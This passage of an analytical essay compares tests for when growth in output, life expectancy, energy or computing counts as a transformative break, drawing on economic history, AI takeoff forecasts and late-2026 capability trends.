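The estimates fit Garfinkel's idea of a one-off transition better than they fit a smooth curve, since productivity was flat for 350 years and then started to rise. But the very slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500 is within the margin of error. The method assumes that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, which Bouscasse and colleagues call a strong assumption for pre-industrial England. Clark had used wages, rents and returns on capital, and found that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

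The Industrial Revolution's speed as a baseline depends on the starting date chosen. If it began in 1600, productivity growth took more than two centuries to reach even 0.5% a year. A technology that remade an economy within thirty years would be much faster than that, but the difference is considerably smaller if the starting date is 1800.

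## Setting how large or fast a change must be

The last choice is the threshold. Suppose world output has been growing by 3% a year and then grows by 10% a year for 20 years. It ends up 6.7 times as large (1.10²⁰), which would take about 64 years at 3%. Whether this counts as a break depends on the test:

| Test | Formula | Result | Possible threshold | Break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Final output ÷ output now | 6.7 | 10 | No |
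| Growth ratio | New growth rate ÷ old rate | 10 / 3 = 3.3 | 10 | No |
| Years gained | Years the old trend would need − years taken | 64 − 20 = 44 | 10 (moderate) or 100 (large) | Moderate |
| Past fluctuations | (New rate − old rate) ÷ standard deviation of past growth | (10 − 3) / 1.5 = 4.7 | 3 | Yes |
| Structural break | Fit of a model with a break, compared with one without | Much better fit | 5% significance | Yes |

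The standard deviation measures how much growth typically varies from year to year. The 1.5 points here is an assumption.

### Levels, ratios and doublings

A fixed level is the easiest threshold to check, but it doesn't measure speed. If the threshold is ten times present output, it would take 78 years to reach at an ordinary growth rate of 3% a year (ln 10 / ln 1.03) and 24 years at 10%. Twenty years of extraordinary 10% growth would therefore not count as transformative, although 78 years of ordinary growth would.

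A growth ratio measures speed but misleads when the old rate is close to zero. Output per person grew 0.03% a year before 1700. Ten times that rate is 0.3%, which would raise incomes by only 20% over sixty years. If the old rate was exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.

Some ratio tests add a deadline. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in the 2016 survey.

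Christiano's test compares doubling times instead. He calls an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A takeoff can therefore count as slow even if growth eventually reaches 100% a year, as long as output first grows by an average of about 19% a year for four years.

Kokotajlo checked this against history for the research group AI Impacts by asking whether output had ever doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or less. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution was not one of the cases, so by this test it was gradual.

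Both exceptions rest on very poor data, and a note from May 2020 describes the spreadsheet behind the check as "temporarily wrong". The finding about the Industrial Revolution seems more reliable, because the estimates show growth rising over several doublings.

AI could also improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. The AI part can grow quickly for years while it is too small to affect the total, then dominate almost at once. In a reply to the post, a reader worked through a case where AI output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles in one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. But over the four years before that, AI had grown from almost nothing to 100%, so output had already doubled and the takeoff counts as slow.

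The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI output triples every year. If it quadruples instead, and human output grows by 3% a year, world output rises only about 1.7-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The takeoff now counts as fast, even though progress is smooth in both cases.

### Years of progress gained

Measuring a jump in years of past progress makes it possible to compare bridges with explosives. The formula is

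years gained = (actual value − value expected from the trend) / the trend's yearly change

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. The trend predicts 610 today. If the actual figure is 800, the measure is 190 above the trend, which is 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

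AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change and found data for 38 trends. At each data point, its researchers extended the previous trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and measured how many years early the new value had arrived. They counted anything over 10 years as a substantial discontinuity and anything over 100 as a large one. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

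They found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, including these:

| Event | Measure | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
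| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to have one.

A jump equal to centuries of earlier progress on one measure can matter surprisingly little. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, as Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. AI Impacts found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.7 for its other measures. The printing press, by contrast, produced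 no robust jump in the number of books, but it more clearly cut the doubling time of book production, from 104 years to 43.

Discontinuities may still be a useful warning that the rate of progress is changing. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

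The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends from past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fitted the data better. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same point about world output and the Industrial Revolution.

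The frequency of the data also matters. With one figure every 20 years, 10% annual growth shows up as a jump 44 years ahead of the old trend. With yearly figures, each year brings 3.2 years of progress at the old rate, a jump of only 2.2 years, so no single point reaches even the 10-year threshold. AI Impacts' method is good at finding sudden jumps but can miss a fast, steady climb unless the whole climb is measured against the earlier trend.

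### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies this way of measuring to technology as a whole. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. It illustrates this pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. People would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, the Second World War would last about seven months, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

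They measure a century's worth of progress with a standard model of research:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology improves steadily by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A hundred years of that raises productivity about 3.5-fold. Achieving the same rise in ten years requires productivity growth of about 13% a year and puts technology 90 years ahead of its trend.

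In the model, progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times the research effort immediately (10^(1/0.75)). Effort must then grow by 40% a year because the remaining ideas keep getting harder to find, so it rises roughly 600-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which would bring more than 300 years of progress.

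MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments and equipment would slow this down, so they raise the required effort to 10,000-fold. In a footnote, they consider a model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In that model, ten million times the effort raises productivity growth to 19.6% a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under those assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

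Their list of what the last century brought includes quantum theory, oral contraceptives and decolonization, but a 3.5-fold rise in productivity captures little of any of them. The size of a century's worth of progress also depends on which century is the baseline. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that productivity in seventeenth-century England grew by 2% a decade, or about 22% over the century. At 1.25% a year, the same rise takes 16 years, so by seventeenth-century standards the modern world has long been making a century's worth of progress in less than two decades.

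The thought experiment gives a good reason to care about the speed of change as well as the level of technology reached. Faster research would not make people think faster or elections happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through such a speed-up to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Someone who wants to know whether institutions can keep up should therefore use a test based on speed, even if slower change would eventually reach the same level of technology.

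### Fluctuations and structural breaks

Muehlhauser tests the 36-year gain in life expectancy against past fluctuations by comparing it with the 5-year pre-industrial range. This test is only as reliable as the record of those fluctuations, and a smoothed record like his understates them, which makes almost any later change look large.

Yearly fluctuations partly cancel out when growth is averaged over several years. If each year's growth varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, the average over n years has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ at 1.5 points, a half-point rise in growth that lasts 36 years is two standard deviations above the old rate. It would be detectable, but few people would call it transformative. In practice, good years tend to follow good years, so detecting the change takes longer than the formula suggests.

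Tests for a structural break check whether one pattern can describe a whole series. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes the approach that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998 as the most widely used for several breaks. Suppose growth over eight years is 2, 4, 3, 3, 9, 11, 10 and 10%. If a single average of 6.5% is used for all eight years, the squared errors add up to 102. With separate averages for the first and last four years, they add up to only 4. Splitting the series one year earlier gives about 43, and one year later about 31. The method chooses the split with the smallest total, so it puts the break after the fourth year.

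The improvement in fit gives a test statistic:

F = (102 − 4) / (4 / 6) = 147

Here 6 is the number of years minus two, one for each average. Searching for the best date will find some improvement even in random data, so the cut-off has to be higher. In large samples, the usual 5% cut-off is about 3.8 for a date chosen in advance and about 8.6 for one found by searching. If the test finds one break, the researcher tests for a second, then a third. Researchers also set a minimum length for each segment, so the method cannot detect a break in the most recent months. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026), which looked for breaks in monthly car registrations in New Zealand, used a minimum of 10 months.

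Even good data can leave it unclear whether a trend has broken. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) dates a break in postwar US growth to the first quarter of 1973. But *Fractional trends and cycles in macroeconomic time series* (2020) finds that adding a 1973 break does little to improve a model whose trend can already drift slowly. The p-value, which is the chance of an improvement at least this large if there was no break, was 0.05 for GDP, 0.12 for industrial production and 0.38 for investment. *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025) similarly finds that evidence of instability in US growth is much weaker under a more robust test.

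If decades of quarterly figures can't settle whether US growth changed abruptly or gradually in the 1970s, rough estimates a century apart are unlikely to settle the same question for ancient output. Tests for structural breaks also don't measure how important a change is. A small change in a very steady series can easily pass them, so a structural break is at most one condition for a transformative change.

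### How long a change must last

A recovery can be mistaken for transformative change for years. Suppose a war destroys 40% of a country's output and the economy then grows by 10% a year. Output regains its pre-war level after a little over five years, but takes almost eight to catch up with its pre-war trend of 3% growth. Throughout the recovery, the growth ratio is 3.3, the same as in the 20-year case. Measuring years gained against the pre-war trend avoids this mistake, because the economy is behind that trend until the eighth year.

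Economists who study growth in single countries have a definition designed to exclude such cases. Growth in output per person must rise by at least 2 percentage points, stay higher for at least eight years and reach at least 3.5% a year. Output must also pass its earlier peak, which rules out a pure recovery. A long boom can still meet all these conditions, and the world's boom from 1950 to 1973 lasted almost three times as long as the eight-year minimum.

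Requiring a change to last before counting it reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Kokotajlo gives the example of US output doubling in 15 years and then doubling again in 7. He suggests that a cautious observer would wait until the end of the second doubling to say that the economy might be entering a faster mode of growth. By then 22 years have passed and output has quadrupled. That delay is acceptable for a historian but too long for an official trying to prepare for the change.

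### When the tests would have detected the Industrial Revolution

DeLong's estimates put world output at about 100 billion dollars in 1700, 129 billion in 1750, 175 billion in 1800, 360 billion in 1850 and 1,103 billion in 1900. With these figures and his estimates of output per person, the tests give very different dates:

| Test and threshold | First date in the series that passes |
|---|---|
| Years gained: output 100 years ahead of its 0.15% trend | 1750 |
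| Fixed level: output per person above 200 dollars, its earlier ceiling | 1850 |
| Growth ratio: output growing ten times as fast as from 1000 to 1700 | 1900 |
| Past fluctuations: output per person above its ceiling by more than its whole earlier range | 1900 |
| Christiano's test, scaled to any doubling time | Never |

The growth ratio narrowly fails in 1850, at 9.7. The years-gained test triggers first because the old trend was so slow that a modest rise in output equalled more than a century of growth at that rate. But it would also have triggered earlier. According to Kokotajlo, world output fell over the two centuries before 1300, then doubled over the next three. At the trend rate of 0.15% a year, doubling takes about 460 years, so by 1600 output was about 160 years ahead of trend, partly because it was recovering from the earlier fall.

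A structural break test can give the earliest date. Bouscasse and colleagues used one to date the start of English productivity growth to 1600, but they did so in hindsight, with data up to 1870.

All these dates are too early for someone living at the time. Nobody in 1750 had estimates of world output, and governments began publishing regular national accounts only in the twentieth century. People at the time could have applied the tests only to particular places and industries, such as Lancashire's cotton mills, and some local booms would have produced false alarms.

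### Thresholds for catastrophe

The same tests work for losses, but history offers no example of a loss as large as the gains since 1800. Muehlhauser looked for one among the deadliest events of recorded history, counting deaths within about three decades. His largest estimates, with the two world wars for comparison, are:

| Catastrophe | Years | Share of world population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
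| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Xin Dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty, China | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

The death tolls are uncertain. Muehlhauser traced a popular figure of 200 million deaths in the Black Death to a 1988 magazine article that had added together several pandemics centuries apart. But none of these events seems to have had a lasting effect even on the size of the world's population. On a graph of world population, the Second World War appears as a small kink in a rising line.

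He guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a transformative catastrophe if an event killed 15% of the world's people. He took the combined death toll of the First World War and the influenza pandemic, about 4.1% of the world's people, multiplied it by four to get 16.4%, and rounded down. He based the figure on modern events because he thought medieval ones might be a poor guide. Before industrialization, populations tended to return to the size the land could feed, whereas modern growth might be easier to derail.

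The weak part is the multiplication by four, which he says he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Twice the toll would give 8%, and ten times would give 41%. The historical record gives no basis for choosing between them, because no event on the list killed even 10%. He quotes Nick Beckstead, who compares the problem to someone with little experience of saplings guessing whether one that has lost 40% of its branches will still become a great tree.

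The share of people killed is also an indirect measure of what Muehlhauser fears, a return to pre-industrial conditions. A 15% loss today would leave about 7 billion people, roughly as many as were alive in 2011. Output per person would have to fall about 97% from its 2000 level to return to that of 1800. The 15% figure is therefore a guess about where the risk of a much deeper collapse becomes serious, rather than a transformative loss in itself, and that risk depends on what else the event destroys. Muehlhauser notes that a global dictatorship could also reverse the gains in human well-being while killing far fewer people.

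### Errors in reading the record

One can test whether a sudden bend in a linear chart is real by cutting the chart off a few decades earlier and stretching the rest to the same height. If the bend moves to the new end, it comes from steady compounding. Linear charts can also hide real breaks. Grace points out that the jump from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was worth more than 2,000 years of progress, almost disappears once the second cable is on the chart.

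Someone who chooses the start or end date after seeing the data can produce almost any trend. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by more than 6% in 2021. Growth in 2021 alone was twice the usual rate, but the average over the two years was about 1.5% a year. If moving the dates by a year or two changes the verdict, that is a sign of this error.

People also move thresholds once something reaches them. In early 2023, the best AI models did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later they outscored experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse rightly add that this doesn't show the models are close to replacing researchers, but anyone who had named that test as the threshold would have had to accept the result or explain why it was the wrong test. To avoid such disputes, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point for the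 start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. People would still have to agree on how to measure that share. A revised threshold is easier to trust if the people who revise it also apply it to past cases.

The hardest error to spot is searching through many series until one of them breaks. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and someone applies it to 38 independent series, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁸, or 86%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% for each series. AI Impacts reports how many trends it examined and warns that it chose them for being likely to jump, so readers can allow for the selection. Someone who presents a single dramatic curve usually doesn't say how many flat ones they passed over.

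## Judging the same futures against different baselines

A future can pass the threshold on one measure and miss it on another. Someone who tracks output, life expectancy, energy and computing therefore needs a rule for combining the results into one judgment.

### Rules for combining measures

Bostrom counts a future as posthuman if it meets any one of his measures. A world of a trillion people would qualify even if they lived no longer and suffered no less than people do now. This rule suits someone who wants to avoid missing any transformative change. But each measure added to the list makes it more likely that a future will count as transformative.

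A stricter rule requires all the measures to move together. Muehlhauser never states this rule, but his case about the Industrial Revolution is persuasive largely because his six measures turned upward together when, as he points out, they could easily have drifted up and down independently. Few people would dispute that a change that passes this test is transformative. But farming would fail it, because it multiplied the population without clearly lengthening life.

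An index combines the measures into a single number, so a large gain in one can offset a loss in another. The best-known index that reaches back before farming is by the historian Ian Morris, who estimated energy capture.

### Morris's social development index

Morris (2010) wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, and thought historians disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. *Social Development* defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. Morris adds that a high score does not mean that people are worthier, luckier or happier.

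He looked for the smallest set of traits that would cover the definition. Each had to be relevant, independent of culture and of the other traits, well documented, convenient to use, and something experts roughly agree on. He chose four:

- energy capture per person
- organization, measured by the population of the largest city
- war-making capacity, which he judged from army sizes, weapons and effectiveness
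- information technology, which combines literacy with the power of the tools for storing and sending information

Each trait is worth up to 250 points in the year 2000, so the maximum for that year is 1,000. The region with the highest value in 2000 gets 250, and every other score is in proportion:

points = 250 × value / highest value in 2000

Americans captured 230,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day in 2000, which earns 250 points on Morris's index. Japan's 104,000 earns 113, and Britain's 38,000 in 1800 earns 41. Scores can pass 1,000 after 2000, and Morris expects at least 5,000 by 2100. The United Nations' Human Development Index can't exceed 1, which makes it less suited to tracking change over time. Morris's index describes leading societies rather than typical ones, because he scores only the leading region of the East and of the West. The leading Western region moves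 from southwest Asia to the Mediterranean, then to northwest Europe and the United States.

Morris weights the traits equally, following the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who in 1956 saw no obvious reason to favour any trait. Morris argues that even if there were a reason, nobody could assume that the same weights had held for 16,000 years.

But equal points in 2000 do not mean equal influence before then. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, found that energy generally supplies 75% or more of the total score. A trait that grew slowly already had many points long ago, while one that grew explosively in the last century had almost none before it. Morris's growth figures for the twentieth century show the effect, if one works back from a region with full marks in 2000:

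| Trait | Growth, 1900–2000 | Points in 1900 | Points in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 2.5-fold | 100 | 250 |
| Organization | 4-fold | 62 | 250 |
| War-making capacity | 50-fold | 5 | 250 |
| Information technology | 80-fold | 3 | 250 |
| Total | | 170 | 1,000 |

Energy's share falls from 59% to 25% in a century. Bayesian Investor worried about the opposite problem, that information and military power were growing so fast they would soon be the only traits that mattered. Both problems come from adding up quantities that grow at very different rates.

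Morris considered using energy alone, since the other traits are ways of using it. He found that the West would still lead the East for 90% of the time since the late Ice Age. He rejected the idea because energy capture has grown far more slowly than the other traits since industrialization, so an energy-only index would distort recent history. (He still gives energy a special place. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, writes that all definitions of prosperity seem to rest on it in the end.)

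His answer to the objection that energy dominates, as Currie reports it, is to take logarithms of the scores before adding them, so that equal multiples count equally, and the pattern stays basically the same. Currie also found much the same pattern in city sizes alone. He considers the broad conclusions reasonably safe, though he would have preferred a scoring method that avoided the bias from the start.

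That defence works for Morris's question of who was ahead and when, but it works less well for judging how large a change was. In the table above, the total rises about sixfold over the twentieth century, while the geometric mean of the four traits (equivalent to averaging their logarithms) rises 14-fold and energy alone rises 2.5-fold. Morris can say that most plausible sets of traits would give similar results because the traits moved together for most of history, but they don't move together in the futures below.

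### Five futures in one table

The five futures are:

- A: output per person and life expectancy stay flat for 50 years.
- B: world output grows 3% a year for 75 years, with life expectancy on trend.
- C: world output grows 10% a year for 20 years.
- D: life expectancy rises by 40 years within 30 years, with output on trend.
- E: computing capacity grows a thousandfold in a decade, with output and life expectancy on trend.

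The verdicts rest on these assumptions:

- **Trend.** Output grows 3% a year, energy use 1.9% and computing capacity 58%. Life expectancy starts at 73 and gains 2.5 years a decade.
- **Acceleration.** Each growth rate, or the yearly gain in life expectancy, starts at its trend value and doubles every 30 years. For output, this is close to the path that Roodman's model implies. For the other measures it is only an illustration.
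- **Level threshold.** Output, energy use or computing capacity reaches five times its present size, or life expectancy reaches 100.
- **Speed threshold.** The measure ends up at least 25 years ahead of the trend or accelerating path, or at least 25 years behind it.
- **Everything else.** Population follows the United Nations projection. Measures that a future doesn't mention stay on trend, with two exceptions. In A, energy use per person and computing capacity are also flat. In C, energy use grows 6.3% a year, which keeps its usual ratio to output growth.

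Each cell gives the verdicts by level, trend and acceleration, in that order. "High" means past the level threshold, "fast" means at least 25 years ahead, "slow" means at least 25 years behind, and a dash means no break.

| Future | Wealth | Life expectancy | Energy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stagnation | – / slow / slow | – / slow / slow | – / slow / slow | – / slow / slow |
| B: steady growth | high / – / slow | – / – / slow | – / – / slow | high / – / slow |
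| C: 10% growth | high / fast / – | – / – / – | – / fast / – | high / – / – |
| D: longer lives | – / – / – | high / fast / fast | – / – / – | high / – / – |
| E: computing boom | – / – / – | – / – / – | – / – / – | high / – / – |

The arithmetic starts with N, the number of years the trend would need to reach the final value. The accelerating path gets there in

t = 30 × log₂(1 + 0.0231 × N)

years, where 0.0231 is ln 2 / 30. C is the earlier example of 10% growth, in which output ends up 6.7 times as large and 44 years ahead of a 3% trend. With N at 64, the accelerating path needs 39 years rather than 20, so output is only 19 years ahead of that. In D, a gain of 40 years takes 160 years at the trend pace and 67 on the accelerating path. It took 30, so life expectancy is 130 years ahead of one and 37 ahead of the other.

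In A, every measure stays within its present range but falls behind its trend. Life expectancy and computing end up 50 years behind, while total output and energy use end up about 40 years behind because population growth still raises both by almost a quarter.

The verdict on wealth in B depends on which of the three baselines is used. Output is 9.2 times as large, exactly on trend, and 32 years behind the accelerating path. Computing shows the same split. Growing at 58% a year for 75 years would multiply capacity almost 10¹⁵-fold, which may be physically impossible, but a fivefold increase takes less than four years. Life expectancy reaches 92 and energy use rises about fourfold. Neither passes its level threshold, and both are 32 years behind the accelerating path.

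In C, wealth shows a break against the level and trend baselines but not against the acceleration baseline, because someone who expects growth to speed up already expects much of the rise. Energy use ends up 3.4 times as large, which is below the level threshold but 45 years ahead of trend. This result assumes that energy use follows output. If the growth came mostly from software, energy use might show no break.

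D's life expectancy of 113 is the only result in the table that counts as a break under all three forms. The gain also exceeds the 36 years that Muehlhauser measured for the industrial era, so it is transformative by that standard. There is no break in wealth or energy.

E is a break only when judged by level. Its thousandfold rise in computing capacity would take 15 years at the old trend for general-purpose computers, so E reaches that capacity five years early. Compared with the recent growth of AI chips, it is four years late. The world's energy use could stay close to trend. If efficiency kept doubling every 1.6 years, the computers would need about 13 times as much electricity as now, but data centres currently account for well under 1% of the world's energy use.

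Other thresholds would change several cells. If a high rating on wealth required output to grow tenfold, B and C would no longer get one. If a break from trend required a measure to be 100 years ahead or behind, only D would still count as one.

The rule for combining measures matters as much as the baseline. If a break on any one measure is enough, every future except A is a break when judged by level, because computing passes its threshold in all the others. Judged by trend, the same rule counts A, C and D as breaks. If all four measures must break together, A, in which nothing happens, is the only break from trend.

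An index that scored these four measures as Morris scored his, giving each 250 points at the start, would rise about 250-fold in E, almost entirely because of computing, while the geometric mean of the measures would rise about sixfold. In D, computing would push the total past 200 million points, of which the extra decades of life would contribute about 110. Anyone who cares about lifespan should therefore keep it out of such a sum, or at least take logarithms first.

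### Late 2026

Measures of machine capability have changed sharply in 2026, while world output has not. The same tests can be applied to the four years since 2022:

| Measure | Recent change | Years ahead of trend | Speed compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 3.1% to 3.5% a year | Under 1 | About the same |
| Life expectancy | 2.9 years a decade since 1995 | Under 1 | 1.2 times |
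| Energy use | About 2% a year | About 0 | About the same |
| AI chip capacity | 3.3-fold a year | 6 | 4 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Steeper fall since February 2026 | 4 to 5 | 7 times |

The trend for AI chips is the 58% growth of general-purpose computing, and the trend for loss is OpenAI's record before February 2026. The accelerating path gives almost the same results over so few years.

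Measured by level, AI chips are far past the fivefold threshold, since growing 3.3-fold a year for four years multiplies the total by almost 120. Measured by years gained, nothing counts as a break yet. Loss has fallen at its faster pace for only about nine months, which puts it four to five years ahead of its earlier trend. At this pace it would be 25 years ahead in early 2030, but it would have to fall by more than 0.6 from its February 2026 level, and it may reach its minimum first. Measured by growth ratio, the change in loss already counts as a break if the threshold is five, but not if it is ten.

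A 25-year threshold also can't detect a slowdown over four years, because even with no growth at all, a measure would fall only four years behind. The evidence that output has fallen short of an accelerating path comes from the decades since 1960.

World output would probably not be accelerating even without the war in the Middle East. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects the closure of the Strait of Hormuz to reduce world growth by a net 0.3 percentage points or so this year. Without that loss, the forecast would be 3.4% instead of 3.1%. Growth varies widely between countries, however. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the April forecast. The IMF expects output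 to shrink by 16% in Iraq and 15.6% in Qatar, while Global Times gives India's growth as 7%. Judged against a baseline for people in Iraq, this year would therefore be a severe downward break, even though total world output shows no break.

How to interpret the evidence from late 2026 depends on the decision. A forecaster asked about world output in 2028 should start from growth of 3% to 3.5%, because output growth has stayed near that rate while machine capability jumped. The capability figures are a reason to allow for much higher growth, particularly in later years. If the question is what AI will be able to do in 2028, the output figures hardly matter, and the forecaster mainly has to judge whether the faster pace of AI progress will last.

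A funder who judges by output would see no urgency and might prefer problems that are already harming people. One who judges by capability would pay for preparation now, since it takes years to train researchers and build institutions. Judging by capability seems more useful here, because a funder can act on a modest probability and stop if the trend fades, but can't recover the years lost by waiting for growth to rise.

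The output figures give a legislator little support for emergency economic measures, such as a new system for sharing gains that haven't arrived yet. The capability figures support requiring companies to test their models and report the results, but they don't justify writing a loss threshold into law, because the record comes from one company's tests on its own code. A law could use independent capability tests to trigger inspections, and changes in wages or employment to trigger economic support.

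### A written procedure

To avoid choosing a baseline that suits the result, people can write one sentence that states the purpose, quantity, people, period, form and threshold before they look at the outcome. For example:

> To decide whether finance ministries should plan for much faster growth, we will count it as a break if, before 2050, total world output reaches a level at least 25 years earlier than it would at a steady 3% growth rate, the average since 1973.

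After applying the sentence, they should change one choice at a time and report which changes reverse the verdict. If C began now, its output would be 44 years ahead after 20 years, so it would count as a break. The alternatives give:

| Choice changed | Alternative | Result | Verdict reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare with life before industry, when output grew 0.15% a year | Over 1,200 years ahead | No |
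| Quantity | Life expectancy | On trend | Yes |
| People | The median person, if all the extra growth goes to the richest tenth | On trend | Yes |
| Period | 1950 to 1973, when output grew 4.9% a year | 20 years ahead | Yes |
| Form | Accelerating path | 19 years ahead | Yes |
| Form | Level of five times present output | 6.7 times | No |
| Threshold | 10 years | 44 years ahead | No |
| Threshold | 100 years | 44 years ahead | Yes |

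The baseline's purpose has no numerical value, so changing it means changing another choice to suit, in this case the period. An accurate report on future C would say that output departed from the growth of the past half-century, but not from that of the post-war boom or from an accelerating path.

The result for D is more robust. Its gain in life expectancy is a break whether we compare it with the baseline's level, trend or acceleration, and it still passes if we raise the threshold to 100 years. However, D fails if we measure output or energy use instead.

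Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that change the verdict. In C, raising the threshold from 25 to 42 years does not change the verdict, and neither does raising the trend from 3% to 3.2%. Making both changes reverses it, because output is then only about 40 years ahead, which is below the 42-year threshold. When a result passes narrowly, changing two choices at once is a useful check.
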